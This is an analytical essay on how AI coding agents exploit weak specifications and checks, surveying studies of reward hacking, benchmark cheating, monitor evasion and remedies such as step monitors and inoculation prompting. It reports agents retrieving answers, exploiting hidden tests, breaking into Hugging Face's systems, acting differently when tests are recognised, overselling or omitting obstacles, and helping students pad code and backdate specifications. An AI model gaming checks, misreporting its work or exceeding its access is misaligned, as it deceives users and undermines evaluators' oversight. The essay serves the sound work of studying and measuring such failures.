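Mutation testing offers a more mechanical method. *MutDafny* (2025) applies it to programs in Dafny, where a mutant that still passes verification suggests that the specification is too weak. Fonseca and colleagues built a similar tool after finding the omission about repeated messages. Mutation testing can expose a missing requirement only if the program already meets it, because the mutant has to break it. Grabowski's reviewer can also find behaviour missing from both the program and its specification, if someone wrote that behaviour in the goal.

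### Whether a shorter text solves the problem

Formal proof does not guarantee that a specification matches its intent, but its defenders can argue that it leaves a much shorter text to check for that match. This argument is most convincing in mathematics. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A reader can compare that line with its formal version and leave the proof to the checker. If the formal version had omitted "positive", it would have been false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and no valid proof could exist. Checkers can have bugs too, and Lean (2026) fixed one in July that could let a malicious program pass off a false proof.

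Settling the formal statement before anyone has a proof also helps. *Formal Conjectures* already contained a formal version of the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials, when a counterexample appeared in 2026, so mathematicians could check the counterexample against a statement that nobody had written to suit it.

But short statements are not always easy to judge. Fermat's theorem needs only whole numbers and powers, while most research problems depend on further definitions, any of which can contain an error like the one about odd coefficients. Software specifications are harder still, because they often omit important requirements. Experts approved the specification for common elements, which was incomplete even though both of its conditions were true of every correct answer. Fonseca and colleagues write that they did not notice at first that the specification allowed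 repeated messages to count twice.

The person who knows the intent may also be unable to read a formal specification. The analyst with the faulty measurements can't be expected to spot a missing "if and only if". But if a tool showed her an output that the specification wrongly accepts, such as an empty list for the inputs [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], she would see the mistake without reading the formula.

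## Observation of systems in use

Records of systems in use can reveal conflicts between a rule and its purpose that no researcher planned. They are harder to interpret than experiments because they cover only what someone chose to record, and because the right result is often unknown.

### Two failures without AI agents

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to find people it had overpaid in benefits. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records typically covered a whole year. The software spread the yearly figure evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 from July to December, lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits from January to June. The software would have calculated her income as A$500 in every fortnight of the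 year. Unless she could prove otherwise, she would have received a demand for money she didn't owe.

The software followed its rule, but the rule assumed a steady income, which people who claim benefits for only part of a year often don't have. In 2021 a Federal Court judge put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The royal commission's 2023 report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way didn't fit the law, so the failure was more than a drafting oversight.

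Volkswagen deliberately evaded limits on diesel emissions. In the official laboratory test, a car follows a fixed driving pattern on rollers. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised this test from signals such as speed and steering wheel position. The cars ran their emission controls in full during the test and reduced them on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. More laboratory tests would not have revealed it, because the software would have recognised those too.

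### Transcripts of real coding sessions

A transcript of a coding agent's work for a real user is the nearest equivalent of a road test. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published *Measuring Coding Agent Misalignment in the Wild*, a study of transcripts from a collection called SWE-chat. Its researchers looked for agents that lied about how well a task had gone ("overselling") or weakened monitoring or review ("monitor evasion"). According to Rogero, they found high rates of both and judged nearly 2 percent of the transcripts severe, meaning flagrant or highly consequential.

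At that rate, a developer who runs ten sessions a day would encounter a severe case about once a week. But her sessions may not resemble those in the collection, which contains only work that someone recorded and passed on. It probably includes few confidential projects from large companies. Severity also depends on what the agent was working on, so the same behaviour might be trivial in a hobby project and serious in a hospital's software.

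Labelling errors can greatly distort a rate as low as this one. Large collections have too many transcripts for people to read, so reviewers usually have an AI model label them. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 sessions are severe, and that the model finds 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,900. The reported rate will be 1.9 percent (189 sessions), about twice the true rate, and more than half of the flagged sessions will not be severe. If the model instead misses half of the severe sessions and makes no false flags, a reported rate of 1.9 percent means a true rate of 3.8 percent. Checking samples by hand can reveal both kinds of error, but the sample of unflagged sessions has to be large because few of them are severe.

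Overselling is also hard to judge because a transcript can show that an agent's closing message was false, but not always whether the agent knew it was. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, agents described complete libraries that didn't exist, and the researchers could not tell whether this was deceit or a mistake.

### Evaluations in which agents found the answers

Evaluators keep much fuller records than most users, so many reports of unplanned shortcuts come from evaluations. In late 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, reported that some agents had cheated on SWE-bench Verified by searching a project's version history for information about its future state. In other tests, the evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 percent.

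NIST counts a solution as cheating in an evaluation if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if no rule forbade it and regardless of what the model understood. Its reasons are that the result may be a poor guide to how the model would perform elsewhere, and that comparisons are unfair to models that follow the intent of the instructions more closely. This definition avoids the argument about whether a model such as GPT-6 Astra should have known that it was not allowed to use a chess engine. Under this definition, the same act can be cheating in an evaluation and good work in ordinary use. A developer with a broken program would usually be glad if her agent found a published fix, but an evaluator would not learn from this whether the agent can work out a fix itself.

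Looking up answers can account for much of a score. In June 2026 Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, had an AI model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. Rogero reports that the reviewing model judged 63 percent of the successful solutions to have come from retrieving a known fix. The agent might still have solved some of those tasks without the fix. Suppose it succeeded in 600 of the 731 runs and looked up the solution in 378 of them. Its score would fall from 82 to 30 percent if it could have solved none of the 378 unaided, and to 56 percent if it could have solved half. Rerunning the tasks with the source of the answers blocked, as Scale AI did, measures the difference directly, as long as the agent doesn't find another source.

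Days later, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had gone further than searching for published answers. On one task, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It cheated more often on METR's main set of software tasks than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, and METR did not consider the results a robust measure of what the model could do. Evaluators have no good way to score such runs as successes or failures, because the model didn't do the required work but might have been able to do it honestly. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for a way to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

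How often a model tries to reward hack also depends on the task. Rogero cites a METR report in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 percent of attempts at an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. Anthropic found only 18 runs in which the same model tried to recover the answer key to BrowseComp, a test of online research, and it succeeded in two of them. The 18 can't be converted into a rate without the total number of runs, but the two results, read separately, would give very different impressions of the model.

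### The effect of the denominator

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. In these tasks, a model usually has to break into a practice system and retrieve a secret text, called a flag, as proof of success. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed an average of 41.5 percent of the tasks, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the flag directly from the evaluation system's files.

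Kouremetis reports that 37.1 percent of passes involved cheating, and contrasts this with two earlier reviews. NIST found cheating in 0.3 percent of its logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and another study found it in 3.4 percent of successful runs. The NIST figure is not directly comparable because the logs include failed runs. In Kouremetis's data, 41.5 percent of all runs passed and 26.1 percent passed without cheating, so about 15 percent of all runs were cheated passes. That is about 50 times the NIST rate, rather than more than 100 times.

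The rest must have other causes. The models differed, and a model can look up a solution only if it has internet access and someone has published one. The reviewers may also have defined cheating differently or read the logs more or less carefully. The higher figure, which Kouremetis describes as the "ground truth", applies only to 22 models on 23 tasks, and the lower figures may have been accurate for the runs they covered.

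### What users report

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, mostly from technical forums and bug trackers. An AI model assigned each complaint to one or more categories. The site describes the complaints as "Reports, not verified events".

| Label | Share of reports | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 43.4% | 1,566 |
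| Other misalignment | 43.1% | 1,555 |
| Destructive actions | 17.2% | 622 |
| Sycophancy | 9.1% | 328 |
| Unauthorised access | 6.6% | 237 |
| Reward hacking | 6.0% | 217 |
| Metric spoofing | 2.4% | 87 |
| Test tampering | 1.2% | 45 |

Despite the site's name, only 6 percent of the reports carry the label "reward hacking". Adding the closely related labels "metric spoofing" and "test tampering" brings the share to at most 10 percent. Overeagerness, where an agent does more than the user asked or allowed, is far more common. An overeager agent may understand the goal but ignore the limits on how to reach it, like the agent in the Genie coefficient essay that hacks an airline to book a seat. The labels are imprecise, though. The catch-all "other misalignment" is almost as large as overeagerness, so drawing the boundaries between categories differently could change these figures considerably.

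The 6 percent figure also probably understates how much reward hacking these users encountered. Someone whose agent deletes a folder will notice and may complain. But a program that works only on the visible tests looks finished until it fails, and even then its user may report an ordinary bug. The site also publishes only labels that its AI model assigned with at least 90 percent confidence, which could exclude more of the cases that are hard to recognise.

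Selection may distort the severity figures in the opposite direction, because people are more likely to write about a lost database than about a badly named file. The AI model rated 3.4 percent of the reports severe and 17.1 percent significant, and the shares among all failures may be lower. The collection also cannot be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many sessions produced the 3,607 reports. If reports double in a year while users triple, agents may have become more reliable. The reports are more useful as a list of failures to test for than as a measure of how common each one is.

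### Students who met a line count

*Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) reports that students in a Latin American university course used coding agents to game a specification. Eighteen pairs of students had a week, from 29 September to 6 October 2026, to build an application of at least 100,000 lines of code with agents. The assignment was worth 30 percent of the grade. The teachers chose a target that nobody could reach by hand so that students would have to work with agents at a large scale.

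All three pairs that met the target had padded their applications with generated code that the applications never used. The results are very different without this filler and the scripts that produced it.

| Application | Lines counted | Filler and its scripts | Lines left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | 201,848 | 195,137 | 6,711 |
| UmbraTrail | 196,302 | 67,850 | 128,452 |
| DeliveryFast | 137,733 | 136,991 | 742 |

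In Trim, the filler was 13,000 tests that tested nothing in the application. One of them checked that 179 was no greater than 1,000. The commit message, the note attached to a code change, called the addition an "absurd increase in the metrics". DeliveryFast contained thousands of nearly identical functions that nothing called.

One DeliveryFast student told the agent they needed 100,000 lines and asked what to do. The agent suggested generating them automatically, wrote the script and later enlarged its output on request, without mentioning that the code would be useless. In UmbraTrail, the agent warned that files created only to reach the target would be "artificial inflation to deceive the academic metric", but the filler was added the next day anyway. Pinto and colleagues hold the students responsible because they had the incentive and made the decisions, but point out that an agent reduces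 the effort of padding to a single prompt.

As a process check, the assignment also required students to write a dated specification for each part before the code, and forbade them to rewrite the project's history. On the day of the deadline, the UmbraTrail pair had no specifications, and one of the students asked the agent for some that would appear to date from the project's first day. The pair then replaced the history of 39 changes with one of 75, including 22 that added specifications. Three of these were dated before the project existed. Pinto and colleagues found the original history through the activity log kept by GitHub, which hosted the project. A process check depends on the reliability of the record it uses, and this one improved when the researchers used a log that the students could not edit.

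Honest students also had less control over their specifications than the assignment intended. Agents committed at least 69 percent of the 277 specifications, some after a prompt as short as "you can write the spec". Code that matches such a specification follows the agent's interpretation of the request, which the student may never have examined. On average, the students were also poorly placed to notice a mismatch in the code. In a survey of 33 of them, the median student had read 30 percent of the generated code before accepting it, and only 36 percent believed they could judge whether it was correct.

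All three pairs that met the target had used filler, but they were only three of the 18 pairs in the study, so the rate of filler use depends heavily on the denominator. A target that was unreachable without filler, a short deadline and a large share of the grade probably encouraged it, which makes the rate weak evidence about other courses. The study was more careful about labelling, as two of the researchers inspected the files that its automatic search had flagged for apparently unused code. The search had flagged files in 17 of the 18 projects, but the researchers found legitimate explanations in all except the three in the table. Reporting the automatic flags as findings would have wrongly implicated 14 pairs.

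### Whether the newest models cheat less

Rogero wrote in September 2026 that the evidence on whether more capable models cheat more was mixed. Since then, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic have cheated much less in tests than most competing models. The broadest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which each cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results, including those for the Claude models.

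| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest cheating rates. Rates also appear to have fallen within companies. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, although Flash may not be a direct predecessor of any of them. The lower rate for Claude Opus 5.5 fits the experiments in which it never exploited a faulty test.

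Small differences near the top of the table mean little. Gray Swan repeats each version of a scenario five times, so a model that cheated once in five runs of a single scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8 percent. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly. In one run that it counted as cheating, an agent that had to free space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. Many users would call this reckless or overeager.

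The benchmark's tasks are described as ordinary, but researchers wrote them, and an average over 25 chosen scenarios does not measure the rate in everyday work. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. It sells private evaluations to AI developers but says it pays for the public ones itself.

The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs on a benchmark still in development, and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent. Gray Swan found a rate of 4.1 percent for both models. Both results support a low rate for Fable 5.2, but the gap between the models differs, probably because the benchmarks contain different temptations to cheat.

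A model might also cheat less because it recognises a test. In one environment where Fable 5.2 often cheated, peralice added a line to the prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. The same line had almost no effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent. The result comes from a single environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if Fable 5.2 can recognise a behavioural test without being told, it could cheat more often in ordinary work than in the test.

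Anthropic has examined its models' internals for signs that they recognise tests. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, which was released together with Fable 5.2. In 43 percent of transcripts from an automated audit, an AI judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a substantive choice. The figure was 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without that information, the figures give reason to doubt the low cheating rates but can't be used to correct them.

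The newest models also don't always report their work accurately. When peralice skimmed the runs of Fable 5.2 that AI graders had marked as cheating, the graders seemed wrong because the model's explanations looked honest. On closer reading, peralice found that the numbers the model reported using differed slightly from those in its code, and that the difference mattered. A reviewer who trusted the explanations would have recorded these runs as honest and arrived at an even lower cheating rate.

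OpenAI reported a related problem when it announced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026. In its own tests, the two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two other tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. An agent that doesn't mention a missing file hasn't necessarily gamed anything, so a benchmark that counts only shortcuts may give it a perfect score even though its user will believe that the work is complete.

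## Trials of methods for narrowing the gap

The newest models cheat less in tests, but their developers changed many things at once, so the lower rates don't show which change helped. A trial can isolate the effect of a single remedy by running the same tasks with and without it. Researchers have tried rules files to reduce omitted requirements, a special kind of questioning to reduce departures from clear requirements, and monitoring to compensate for checks that cover too little. A fourth remedy leaves a faulty reward in place and is meant to limit what a model learns from it.

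### A page of standing rules

The obvious remedy for an omitted requirement is to write it down. Many software teams keep a file of standing instructions for coding agents in each project, often called AGENTS.md. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested a 278-word file of this kind on small web applications, each with a three-step task and 5 to 12 hidden tests. Agents did every task with no file, with the rules file, and with a neutral file of the same length that contained no checkable rule. Claude Code worked on 20 applications and three other agents on about 12 each.

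| Agent | Hidden tests passed, no file | Neutral file | Rules file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 95.0% | 97.2% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 100.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| All four | 98.2% | 97.0% | 90.9% |

Nearly all of the drop comes from how Codex CLI handled a conflict between two rules. One rule required programs to demand a unique key with any request that a caller might retry, such as a payment, so that a repeated request would take effect only once. The other told agents to implement exactly what each task specified. Codex CLI demanded the key even where the task hadn't mentioned one, and the hidden tests failed because they never sent a key. The other three agents followed the task.

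In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported the task complete even though its code failed more than half of the hidden tests. The code had passed all of Codex CLI's own tests because they were based on the same interpretation of the rules as the code.

Dhuri concedes that this reading is defensible, because the file also told agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. A developer who wanted the key everywhere would call the failed tests false rejections. Each agent did each task only once, so the trial doesn't show how often Codex CLI would read the file this way. In Ozer and Nti's experiments, adding a sentence that settled which instruction took priority ended the cheating. A similar sentence might have helped here, but Dhuri didn't try one.

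The trial had little chance of showing a benefit, because the agents made none of the bugs that the rules were meant to prevent, even without the file. An automatic search for such bugs raised 31 alarms across the three conditions, all of them false.

The file may have helped in a separate set of tasks, where agents could find an access token that nobody had given them. OpenCode used the token in all five runs without the file. With the file, which forbade this, it tried to use a token it had found in only one run of five. That request was blocked by a filter between the agent and the service, which Dhuri calls a gate. The gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests that agents sent through it, with or without the file. A gate works only where someone can list the forbidden requests in advance.

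Gloaguen (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested instruction files for coding agents on tasks from real software projects. The files didn't generally raise the share of tasks solved, and they increased running costs by more than 20 percent. The agents did follow the instructions, so Gloaguen still considers the files useful for stating unusual coding practices. The remedy seems sound for those practices, because an agent couldn't have guessed them, but it is a poor way to improve the rest of an agent's work.

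### Asking an agent where it departs from the task

More rules don't help when an agent has read a clear requirement and decided not to meet it. Wang and Zhang call one form of this behavior "specification satisficing", after the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough. It occurs when an agent considers a choice that would meet the requirement, commits to another that doesn't, and accepts the second choice for a reason that the task description doesn't support.

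The agent that had to repair a record "while preserving structured fields" met all three. Suppose the record has fields a, b and c, and only a was read correctly. The new data has a correct value for b, a different value for a, and nothing for c. If the agent changed only b, c would lose its original error message. To keep that message, which nobody had asked it to do, the agent merged in all the new data, which could overwrite the correct value of a.

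Wang and Zhang sorted the reasons that two models gave on the 113 tasks of DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks.

| Reason for departing from a requirement | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| It can be read another way | 36 | 77 |
| Some cases that it covers won't arise | 22 | 95 |
| A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 |
| It conflicts with another requirement | 13 | 23 |

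Asking an agent to look for mistakes in its work does little about such choices, because the agent still believes its reason for accepting them. Just before the agent starts to write code, Wang and Zhang's method, SATISFIX, sends it a message that appears to come from the people who maintain the task and may revise its description. The message avoids the word "mistake" and asks the agent, as their adviser, to list each requirement it has decided to handle differently from the text, with its choice and its reason.

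In the second step, the agent learns that the maintainers didn't send the message and that the task hasn't changed. It has to list the alternatives to each choice and plan how to check them against the task description before it decides and writes the program. In the example, the agent reported that merging the records "violates a strict reading" of the requirement. After rereading the task, it applied the new data only to the failed fields and found a way to keep c's error message as well. Its program passed all 69 tests.

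SATISFIX raised the share of DeepSWE tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved from 44.3 to 50.2 percent, averaged over four runs. That is about seven more tasks out of 113, and the difference is three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Three established methods in which a model reviews its own output raised the share by at most two points. SATISFIX also improved the results of DeepSeek V4 Flash by 3.8 points and Qwen3.8-27B by 5.5 points.

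The adviser's role appears to account for most of the gain. When Wang and Zhang put the same question directly to the agent, it solved 43.4 percent of the tasks, the same as without SATISFIX. An agent trying to finish a task has nothing to report about a choice it considers acceptable, but an adviser on the wording does. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because it used one run of each version, and single runs of the same agent typically vary by about three points.

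The gain was also largest where it should be if the explanation is right. On the 61 tasks in which GPT-5.6 Luna reported and reconsidered a departure, SATISFIX solved 55.7 percent and the ordinary agent 47.1 percent. On the other 52 tasks, their solve rates were almost equal. DeepSeek V4 Flash did worse with SATISFIX on tasks where it had reported three or more departures, perhaps because it had built its plan on them and couldn't rethink them all at once successfully.

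SATISFIX works only on departures that the agent knows about. An agent asked to "remove duplicates" has nothing to report if it keeps one copy of each number, because that satisfies the text even if the user meant something else. Only the user can say what they meant, which is why TiCoder asks them. SATISFIX also depends on a small deception, and Wang and Zhang didn't measure whether this changes how the agent treats later messages.

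### Watching the steps during training

When a model trains on programming tasks, its reward usually comes from tests of the finished code. Developers also want the model to work out the solution itself, which these tests don't check. Suppose one agent finds a bug by reading the code and another downloads the project's published fix. If both produce the same code, any check on the finished code must give them the same reward, however many tests it contains.

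In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team first removed the shortcuts it could foresee by deleting later changes from the projects' histories and cutting off the internet for tasks that didn't need it. After that, agents that tampered with the testing software passed 41 percent of the time, compared with an average of 60 percent. But agents that retrieved a published solution, which happened in 4 percent of runs, passed 72 percent of the time, so training on test results alone would have encouraged agents to retrieve solutions.

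The team therefore added a monitor that checks each run's commands, network requests and edited files against a list of suspicious patterns, such as a search for the original fix. A match lowers the reward. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer looks through a sample of runs for new shortcuts and adds the recurring ones to the list. The results are averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

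| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, shortcut flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests, total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

A check on the finished code would have produced only the total. By that measure, the monitor made the model almost eight points worse, even though the share of solutions without a flagged shortcut rose by 20 points. The model could evidently learn to do properly much of what it had been achieving through shortcuts.

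The trial used the same monitor to train the model and to define a clean solution, which weakens the result. If the model learned a shortcut that wasn't on the list, solutions that use it count as clean. Some of the solutions flagged in the unmonitored run may also have been legitimate, since an agent can open a suspicious page and still solve the problem itself. Either error would make the real improvement smaller than 20 points. A second monitor not used in training could have tested for both, but the paper doesn't report one.

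Rogero notes that training against a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can teach the model to hide its reasoning and keep cheating. The Qwen monitor checked the agent's actions instead. These are harder to hide because an agent can't download a fix without making a request. However, the agent can still look for a source that nobody has thought to list.

### Permission to cheat during training

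Inoculation prompting leaves the faulty check in place and aims to stop cheating in training from spreading into other behaviour. According to Rogero, Anthropic found that models which learned to reward hack also deceived people, disrupted monitors and sabotaged safety research much more often. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

One method is to ask for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt and leave the request out afterwards. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in four settings in *Inoculation Prompting*. For example, they asked models in training for code that works on the supplied tests but fails on other inputs. In effect, this rewrites the specification to match the faulty check. A model that cheats because the prompt asks it to is following instructions, so it doesn't learn to cheat against them.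 Across the four settings, the models picked up less of the unwanted behaviour and lost little ability.

According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reported in November 2025 that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in its reinforcement learning, and that the company had begun using it to train Claude.

Jose and Stastny (2026) independently obtained a similar result in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on ImpossibleBench problems with faulty tests until it cheated almost every time. In the inoculated runs, they stated in the prompt that the only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case". These models also learned to cheat. But in scenarios with an incentive for misconduct, such as blackmailing someone or framing a colleague, they scored about as well as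 models that had never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny found that the permission helped only when it was in the prompt. They tried giving it beforehand by training the model on some 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, but after learning to cheat it was more misaligned than a model that had received no remedy. They also cite another replication from 2026, which found no measurable benefit even from permission in the prompt.

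In 2026, Dubiński and colleagues found that the misbehaviour can return when a later prompt resembles the one used in training. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When the same prompt appeared later, 11.6 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. In another experiment, the training prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, which kept it from taking on a Hitler persona from its training data. Telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters could bring the persona back.

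A developer who tells a coding agent to make all the tests pass may therefore write something close to an inoculation prompt without knowing it. The risk may be smaller for models like Anthropic's, which reason during training and learn from their own attempts. Both features usually reduced the problem without eliminating it in experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, which used small-scale training on fixed examples.

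Part of the benefit of inoculation prompting may come from using the same prompt throughout training, rather than from the permission it gives. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that what a model learns can become tied to a fixed prompt, even an arbitrary one. The unwanted behaviour then fades when the prompt is absent, but behaviour the developer wanted to keep can fade too. The prompt's meaning also seems to matter. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, prompts that asked for the unwanted behaviour worked better than placebo prompts, and the strongest reduced emergent misalignment from about 7 percent to 0.2 or 0.3 percent.

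Suppressing a fault isn't always enough. A model that agrees with a user's false claim must also learn to reject the claim and give the right answer. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested this on greatest common divisor problems and found that inoculated models rarely did so.

### Whether checks have to be rebuilt

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, so developers must keep rebuilding their checks. This fits the team's own experience, in which agents kept retrieving solutions after it had closed the obvious routes. Rogero describes an earlier Qwen project in which agents tried other commands when certain GitHub commands were blocked.

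The monitoring trial doesn't test the conclusion, however, because it compared a monitor that the team kept updating with no monitor at all, rather than with one whose list never changed. Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments also provide some evidence against the conclusion. The stronger grader stayed the same throughout training, and the share of new credits that were wrong showed no upward trend, though the model was small and a more capable one might have found more to exploit. A proof checker can also keep working unchanged as provers improve, as long as it has no bugs and the statement to be proved is the right one. The advice to rebuild therefore applies best to checks with gaps that a better model could find, which includes most tests and graders.

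A more basic objection is that every new check is another specification. The monitor's list can omit a shortcut or penalise good work, because an engineer may have honest reasons for reading a project's history. An AI reviewer adds the new patterns, so someone has to check the reviewer too.

The usual reply is that a new check can have faults as long as they are different ones. Suppose two checks each accept 10 percent of bad results. If their errors are independent, both accept the same bad result only 1 percent of the time. In general,

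share of bad results that both accept = f² + φf(1 − f)

where f is the false-pass rate of each check and φ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for none to 1 for identical errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges. If the two checks were correlated to that degree, they would both accept 4.5 percent of bad results, not 1 percent.

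The same correlation limits what a larger panel can add. The number of independent judges that would carry as much information as k correlated ones is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

which for the nine judges is 2.2. However many judges joined the panel, the figure would never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. On 51 of 1,000 items all nine judges were wrong, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

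Choosing a more varied panel of judges helps only to some extent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more of their errors, which supports mixing developers, but it also found that more accurate models share more errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge and found that errors were correlated even across the two kinds. It suggests that conventions the rubric leaves unstated may be one cause. Changing the judges wouldn't help with that, because they would all apply the same rubric.

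Two checks are less likely to share the same faults if they use different evidence. The Qwen team's tests examined the finished code and its monitor examined the steps, and the monitor flagged about 42 percent of the solutions from the unmonitored run that had passed the tests. Training can erode this advantage because a model rewarded by both checks will learn whatever satisfies both. It therefore makes sense to keep at least one check out of training.

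A check can also be independent because someone else has interpreted the task. Codex CLI's own tests passed in all 36 of its steps with the rules file because they were based on its interpretation, and only Dhuri's hidden tests showed that another interpretation was possible. Dhuri had written both the rules and the hidden tests, and so could say which interpretation was intended. In a company, different people might write the rules and the tests, and they might disagree about what the rules mean.
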